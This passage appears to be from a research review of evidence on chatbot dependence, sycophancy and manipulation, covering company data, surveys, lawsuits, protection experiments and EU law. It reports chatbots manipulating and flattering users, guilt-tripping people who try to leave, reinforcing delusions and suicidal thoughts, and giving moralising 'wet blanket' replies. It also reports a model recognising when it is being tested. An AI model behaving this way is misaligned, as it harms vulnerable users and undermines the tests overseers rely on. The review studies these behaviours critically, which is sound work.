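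In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The researchers could not tell why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

### How many people are attached to ChatGPT

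OpenAI had not studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint research with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that these users numbered 1.2 million, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The same share of today's 1.2 billion would be 1.8 million.

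To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside experts reviewed the guide's definitions, and the company then looked for these patterns in real conversations. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases.

False alarms can make up a large share of the users a detector flags. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are truly attached, and a detector finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 70 people. It would flag 150 users (0.15%), nearly half of them wrongly. The true share could also be higher than the published one if the detector misses many people, including those who are deeply attached but never mention it.

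OpenAI reported at the same time that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80% in live use. In deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. These figures measure the chatbot's replies, not how its users are doing, and a chatbot could respond better to attached users while remaining just as attractive to them. The standard for a good reply is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

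OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its pre-release checks. It introduced a test for it in the *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, and the *GPT-5.1 system card* lists it as part of the safety review. This closes one of the gaps that the GPT-4o episode exposed. However, OpenAI notes in the *GPT-5.6 system card* that such tests use difficult conversations on purpose, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

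*An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new OpenAI tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it gives no new figure for attachment. OpenAI had warned the previous October that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. To find out whether attachment is growing, the company would have to apply the same definition and detector to conversations from different years.

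### The limits of conversation logs

Chat logs show what people typed but little about the rest of their lives. A widower who talks to a chatbot each evening and then phones his daughter may write much the same messages as someone who has stopped answering the phone. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, although dependence develops over many conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only from subtle signals spread across many messages. Its work on connecting these signals has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others.

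Researchers also can't tell from logs what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who sends a breakup message written by Claude and regrets it might otherwise have written a crueller one, or waited and sent nothing. Companies could investigate this by giving randomly chosen users a less agreeable version and asking both groups months later how they and their relationships were doing. OpenAI could already have run such a comparison in April 2025, but it collected ratings and usage data in its live test of GPT-4o instead.

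Some researchers study chat logs from people who have already come to harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Like case reports, logs chosen this way can show how conversations go wrong but not how often.

The largest gap is the missing data from companies that publish nothing. The rates from Anthropic and OpenAI describe two general-purpose assistants, so they can't be assumed to hold for companion apps, whose users often come looking for a relationship. Outsiders can test these apps with simulated users, as De Freitas and colleagues did, but they can't count how many real users are attached to them. A company that looks for harm and publishes what it finds may also get worse headlines than one that never looks, which gives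 it a reason not to publish.

Even companies that publish some figures know more than they release. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an internal document that The New York Times reported on in November 2026. Roughly 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and almost half of these concerned relationships and other problems between people. This is close to the subject where Sharma and colleagues found the highest disempowerment potential in Claude. OpenAI researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions instead of resolving them. The public learned of this warning because an employee gave the document to the newspaper.

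## Surveys, interviews and court cases

Researchers usually have to ask chatbot users whether they are lonely, have tried to stop using chatbots or have lost touch with friends. Some of the worst cases also reach the courts. This evidence covers established users of companion apps, whom the experimental trials mostly missed.

### How common companion use is

In the largest recent survey, the polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low quality. Almost half of young Australians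 with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

The 33% is a rough figure. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) notes that Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. People who answer online surveys may use AI more than others do.

Surveys in the United States give very different figures because their questions differ. The Jed Foundation's *JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence* covers more than 5,500 students, all from schools enrolled in the foundation's mental health programmes. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship, and nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers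 had used an AI companion. Someone who tried a companion app once out of curiosity would count as a user in the 2025 survey, but probably not as someone who talks to AI for companionship in the Jed Foundation's.

Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's media use, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 about chatbots and companions together. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

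In the survey, only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium. This could be a sign of wanting without liking, but people also use search engines without enjoying them much. When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. Most young users don't seem to feel dependent on ChatGPT, though the question allowed only one answer and could have missed people who depend on ChatGPT but chose YouTube.

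In a survey by the research organisation RAND, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Most of these users had not told anyone, so their families would have had little chance to notice bad advice.

### How researchers build a dependence scale

To measure dependence, researchers usually write a questionnaire in several steps:

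1. They choose a definition of addiction, often from research on gambling or gaming.
2. They write statements for each part of the definition, or take them from an older scale and change the name of the product.
3. They ask several hundred users how strongly they agree, and drop statements that don't fit with the rest.
4. They check whether the total score is related to things such as hours of use or depression.
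5. Some also choose a score above which they class a person as dependent.

Many studies of behavioural addiction use six components proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The statements in the table are invented examples of items a scale might use to measure each component.

| Component | Example statement | Ordinary reason to agree |
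|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts | I often think about my next conversation | The person is planning a novel with the chatbot |
| Mood modification: it changes how they feel | I use it to cheer myself up | Many people phone a friend for the same reason |
| Tolerance: they need more for the same effect | I use it for longer than I used to | They have found more uses for it |
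| Withdrawal: they feel bad without it | I get uneasy when I can't use it | They have a deadline and the service is down |
| Conflict: it interferes with the rest of life | It has caused arguments at home | Their partner dislikes AI |
| Relapse: they can't cut down | I have tried to use it less and failed | Their employer expects them to use it |

Critics argue that such scales can classify ordinary heavy use as a disorder. Shen and colleagues cite a review that found too little evidence that people described as addicted to chatbots suffer negative consequences or struggle to function. The usual statistical checks show that answers to a scale's statements are correlated, not that the statements measure an addiction. Satchell and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (2021) by rewording social media addiction scales to ask about spending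 time with friends. They followed the usual steps for developing a scale, and the result classed 69% of their participants as addicted to their friends.

Shen and colleagues respond that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. They note that researchers still argue about the diagnosis of gaming disorder but agree that some gamers suffer serious harm.

A scale's results depend on which symptoms it requires. The main American psychiatric manual lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study, and a person must meet five of its nine criteria within a year to qualify. Someone could do so through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and lying about their gaming, without having lost control of it. The World Health Organization's definition requires impaired control. A chatbot scale with the same requirement would measure individual control better and wrongly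 classify fewer enthusiasts as addicted.

Scales can also miss people who feel dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI, but they did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants mostly described dependence as using chatbots constantly, for efficiency, and handing tasks over to them. They worried about losing their abilities and confidence.

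The dependent group typically gave five out of five to the statement that they used chatbots to make life easier, but only two to the statement that they used them to manage their feelings. The researchers recruited some participants through a newsletter for interns, so work use may be more common in this sample than among companion app users. Still, someone who no longer trusts themselves to write an email without a chatbot has lost some individual control, even if they never crave a conversation with one.

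### People who say they are addicted

Shen and colleagues studied more severe cases by analysing 334 posts and comments about addictive chatbot use from 14 Reddit forums. Users described symptoms that match the components of addiction, including conflict and relapse. Relapse separates compulsion from enthusiasm most clearly, because people who decide to cut down and can't, for example by reinstalling an app two days after deleting it, are failing by their own standard rather than a psychologist's.

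The researchers distinguish three types of addiction: escaping into role-played stories, becoming attached to a simulated companion, and compulsively pursuing information ("epistemic rabbit holes"). In all three, users can get exactly what they want with very little effort, which the researchers compare to having a genie. Some recovery strategies seemed to suit one type better than another. For example, finding a substitute activity may work better for people who escape into role-play.

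Product design can make quitting harder. In 2025, people who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts saw a message warning that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". The message resembles the replies that companion apps gave to simulated users who said goodbye, but it was shown to people who were trying to leave for good.

These accounts can't show how common addiction is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". Nobody examined the users, and some may have used "addicted" loosely. Still, the posts give researchers a reason to look for compulsive use among established users.

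### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but the researchers say they can't tell why. Home life may explain part of the link, since a teenager in an unsafe home might be lonely and also have more reason to confide in a chatbot. Young people with comfortable finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with none of these.

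Panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, can show what tends to come first. If *L* is loneliness and *U* is chatbot use, researchers can estimate two equations from a first and a second survey:

*L*₂ = *a* *L*₁ + *b* *U*₁

*U*₂ = *c* *U*₁ + *d* *L*₁

If *b* is positive, then among people who start out equally lonely, the heavier users tend to be lonelier later. If *d* is positive, then among people who start out using chatbots equally, the lonelier ones tend to use them more later.

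*Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article published by an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults, apparently Folk and Dunn (2026). The study found that more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. We would expect this if loneliness and chatbot use increased each other, but it does not prove that either causes the other. Someone whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in January and become lonely in June, when their partner moves out. Random assignment avoids this problem. In a randomized experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who were paid to stop using AI assistants became slightly less lonely.

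Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adults who had spent over a month using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 (25%) had stopped using the app. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but people who had used it mainly for companionship were not. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

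People who continued to use chatbots intensively had very slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link. A person who began one standard deviation above average in intensity of use ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being through continued use, roughly the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles.

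The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company, but their design can't show which came first. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Well-being was linked to chatbot use measured in the same follow-up survey. The researchers also asked about time with other people only at the follow-up. People who had lost touch with friends for other reasons might therefore have turned to chatbots afterwards.

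Missing participants are another problem. About 60% of the original group had left the website through which the researchers recruited them, and intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could not find out what happened to the people who did not return, so the study would have missed any who had become severely dependent.

### Deaths and delusions in court

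A legal complaint contains one side's allegations. A settlement usually ends a case before a court decides whether the allegations are true, and a ruling that a case may proceed does not decide whether they are true either.

In one of the best-known cases, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She alleged that the company's chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The parties later settled, and the court dismissed the case in October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). As a result, no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

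OpenAI faces a growing number of similar claims. The legal news service Law360 reports in *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* that a Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

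In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. The complaints therefore do not come from eight independent investigations.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine by denying that ChatGPT had caused it and arguing that he had misused the product. A few months earlier, the company had acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This supports the claim that the product had a weakness, but does not establish that the weakness caused any particular death.

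Clinical reports can give more detail about a person's medical history than a legal complaint does. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief and told her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later the psychosis returned, after she had stopped the medication, resumed prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

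The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but they can't establish whether she would have become ill without it, especially since stimulants can contribute to psychosis. Similarly, in many of the lawsuits, a transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote to a distressed person, and the company can be at fault for that even if nobody can determine what the person would have done otherwise.

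### The bankruptcy and sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, Law360 reports in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bankruptcy is therefore not clear evidence that lawsuits can force a harmful product off the market, especially since the product is likely to survive.

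Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, with a separate $20 million bid. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

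The company says that existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. But the models may already have learned from children's chats, and excluding those chats from the sale would not undo that. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used children's personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed that it did so. A coalition of state attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale.

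Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. There is a precedent for going further. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, required the company behind a children's weight-loss app to destroy any models it had built with data from children under 13.

A similar order against Character.AI would be a strong form of collective control, but it could change or remove the companions of adults who have used the app for years.

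## Experiments on protections: warnings, labels, AI literacy, memory limits and user choice

Some protections are milder than destroying a company's models, which affects everyone who uses them. These protections leave the chatbot in place and either help people deal with it, for example through labels, warnings and time limits, or change how it behaves. Researchers have tested only some of them on people. One of the most popular, a label saying that the user is talking to an AI, has had almost no effect on how persuasive the chatbot is.

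### Labels that identify the AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by only 0.1 points, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about two points. Most people believed the labels.

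Labels might matter more in a live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which was instructed to argue for a policy using facts and to hide its aim. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

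| What people saw | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. But this can't explain why the label also made no difference for written messages. Only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought an AI had written it, so many readers did learn something from that label. Knowing who wrote an argument doesn't give people much reason to doubt it, especially if it consists of plausible facts. An AI label also failed to protect people from flattery in the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

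Labels and disclosures may make people rate an AI's arguments as less persuasive without reducing how much those arguments change their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive after a disclosure halfway through the session, but the researchers found no matching change in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came at the same point, so something else about the second half could explain the lower ratings. A company that tested its labels by asking people how persuasive they found the chatbot could therefore wrongly conclude that the labels protect users.

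### Warnings about motives

Seeing the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, probably because it gave people a reason to be suspicious. They reported arguing back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw nothing, so leaving early does not explain the smaller effect. But this protection depends on the operator publishing its real instructions, which someone running a covert campaign would not do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

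A general lesson about AI can be given without the chatbot operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political issues with Grok 4.5. Some participants read the warning first, and everyone then exchanged at least three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued against their view. For participants with no clear view, the researchers chose the chatbot's side at random. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with an uncertainty range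 of 37% to 60%.

The size of the benefit is less certain than this range suggests. The average reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The two calculations weight the experiments and issues differently, so "about half" is a rough figure. The experiments also had no comparison group that talked about an unrelated topic. People who start with a strong opinion often give a slightly milder answer when asked again, so some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion.

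Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no significant difference, so a general reason for suspicion may be enough.

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also weakens accurate persuasion. The warning did not significantly reduce people's overall trust in generative AI, which is encouraging. But nothing in it helps readers tell a fair summary from a selective one, and its effect did not differ detectably between chatbots told to use facts and those told to use emotional appeals. The four-sentence warning might protect someone from a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory, but also make them dismiss one that accurately refutes it.

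The researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation, when people had just read the warning. The experiments therefore don't show whether anyone would remember it a week later, or still notice it after seeing it a hundred times.

### Warnings during a conversation

A warning could instead appear when the chatbot does something suspicious. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool with an animated dog that monitors a conversation and alerts the user to five tactics, including flattery and favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people, who used a chatbot scripted to steer them as they planned a trip and researched a work presentation.

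People followed 71.7% of the recommendations that involved these tactics without the tool, and 53.7% when they got brief alerts during the conversation. Requiring people to write a response to each alert did not work better, as they followed 63.0%. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance. That result doesn't contradict the literacy experiments, because with about 30 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

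The alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was especially hard to spot, with participants flagging it only 4% of the time, and they followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it. Telling users to watch out for flattery is therefore unlikely to be enough.

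Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research showing that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings and are more likely to ignore warnings that interrupt a task. A tool like this could still be useful to someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day, but only a longer trial could show whether it keeps working.

### Limits on memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that remembers personal details, such as a user's divorce, children and worries, is much harder to give up than one that starts afresh each time. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from earlier days, another's received summaries of previous conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in before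 the study.

People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more useful and competent, but these ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. This agrees with the small effects of memory in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. A rule that made chatbots forget everything overnight would probably do little to prevent attachment, at least in the first weeks. Limiting how often people talk to them might do more, but the researchers did not vary the number of sessions, so they could not test this directly.

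Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed, as the number of personal details they shared rose faster when the chatbot remembered them. They shared an average of 3.3 details per conversation, compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet they did not report sharing more. It is hard for people to hold back if they don't notice how much they are revealing, so Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting users easily find and remove personal information they have shared. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a set of design proposals for companion chatbots, also recommends letting users delete memories and leave without guilt or emotional pressure. Neither study tested whether people would use such controls.

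The source of a chatbot's information about the user may also matter. After five days, people whose chatbot either had no personal information or remembered earlier conversations were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems more like a person when it recalls earlier conversations than when it draws on a form. If other researchers confirm the finding, a profile that users write themselves may be safer than a memory that builds up as they talk. However, this is one result among many in the study, and five days is a short time.

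### Break reminders, time limits and user settings

In August 2025, OpenAI began asking users during long ChatGPT sessions whether it was "a good time for a break", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. OpenAI said it measured success by return visits, not by how long people stayed, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). A reminder fits that goal well, since a user who takes a break and comes back still counts as a success. But someone who opens the app 30 times a day for five minutes at a time might never see the reminder.

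No published trial appears to have tested whether these reminders shorten sessions or whether users are later glad of them. The best guide is research on phones, where many people chose to set daily time limits on their apps and then used those apps less. But choosing a limit in advance is different from dismissing a message that a company decided to show. Some companion chatbots also send messages that sound hurt when someone leaves, which social media apps don't usually do. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports that researchers at Drexel University propose giving teenagers usage tracking, emotional check-ins and personalised limits. These would be worth testing, because a limit that users set for themselves comes closest to individual control.

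Another kind of reminder is a message, repeated at intervals, that the chatbot is not human. Researchers interviewed by MSUToday (2026) warn there is little strong evidence that it works. One of them, Celeste Campos-Castillo, argues in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. In that case, a reminder could make confiding feel safer. It could also upset people who are already sad that their companion isn't a person. These arguments draw on related research, and a trial could find the reminders harmless or even useful.

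Companies could also let users choose a less flattering style. This would help people who already want one, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabelled chatbots, a majority preferred the sycophantic one. People might choose differently if they chose in advance and knew the usual effects of each style. A trial could offer the setting to established users and check months later whether they had kept it on, especially after a quarrel, when flattery is most tempting.

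### Changing the model

Changing the model protects people who ignore warnings and never open the settings. The trials that randomly assigned people to chatbots with different personalities also provide evidence for this kind of protection. For example, people given a neutral chatbot were more satisfied with their interactions with other people than those given a sycophantic one. However, researchers designed those chatbots to differ, and a company's old and new models may differ much less.

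Companies mostly publish measurements of the chatbot's replies. To test for emotional reliance, OpenAI now has AI-simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with each model, then calculates the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. The table gives figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

| Model | Compliant replies, May report | Compliant replies, August report |
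|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% | not reported |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | not reported | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | not reported | 96.1% |

OpenAI made a large improvement in October 2025, but these later results show no steady progress. Most of the differences are probably too small to matter. The score for the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, changed by almost a point between the two reports. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable to the June model on emotional reliance and found no increase in undesirable replies in live tests. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's on a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna did not differ significantly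 from their predecessors in the simulated conversations.

Anthropic's June 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 5 show that reducing flattery can have a drawback. The model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Someone who asks whether to apologise to their sister needs an honest answer, but a lecture may send them to a more flattering chatbot. Anthropic also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use. This had only modest effects on its behaviour, but it is a reason to be cautious about good test scores.

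In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi criticises OpenAI's mental health tests for checking only whether the model broke a policy. The test scores, like the company's earlier figures, don't show whether people depend less on its newer models.

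## Laws and company rules on dependence and manipulation

Companies can withdraw a protection, such as a break reminder, at any time unless a law requires it. Such laws cover only certain people and harms, and they work only if someone enforces them. Most rules written specifically for chatbots concern children, suicide or telling people that they are talking to a machine, and few deal with dependence among adults.

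| Rule | Whom it protects | Status | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | Applies since February 2025 | National authorities, in some cases the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Everyone | Applies since August 2026 | The same authorities |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Under-18s | Proposal | The same authorities, if it passes |
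| China's rules on humanlike AI | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Issued in 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| California's companion law | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | In force since January 2026 | Injured users, in court |
| New York's companion law | Everyone | In force since November 2025 | State attorney general |
| US federal bills | Mainly minors | Proposals | Varies by bill |

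### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation, under Article 5(1)(a). According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
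2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. However, the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions.

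The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But optimising for engagement is legal in itself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines say that a companion designed to be more engaging, without manipulation or deception, is unlikely to cause significant harm.

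Much of the behaviour that researchers have measured probably falls below the threshold of significant harm. A companion app that hints at a secret when someone says goodbye is manipulative, but briefly delaying their exit hardly meets it. The Commission does allow for harm that builds up, and says brief effects can count if they occur often. To act against a companion app on that basis, an authority would need evidence of what such delays do to people over months, which nobody has published.

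Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is tailored to individuals, they can examine its effect on those people instead. A chatbot that exploits 2% of its users and treats the rest well would look harmless if authorities considered only the average user.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities and is reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. It covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. It is unclear whether loneliness or grief counts as a social situation, so a widower who becomes dependent on a companion app might have to rely on the general ban.

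Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone can complain to the national authorities. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the consumer organisation BEUC, reviews the law and tests three companion products. It concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against them, partly because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative. Authorities must also show a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, which is hard for the same reasons as in the lawsuits over users' deaths.

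### Disclosure and the code for general-purpose models

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The Commission expects this to reduce deception, but accepts that some techniques may distort people's behaviour despite the notice. The experiments on AI labels support this concern.

The Act also requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse still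 have the same legal duties, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026.

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition fits a chatbot that favours one side in an election better than one that makes a lonely person dependent. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, argues in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that the duty to assess systemic risks also covers public mental health. If he is right, companies would have to consider dependence when it is widespread enough.

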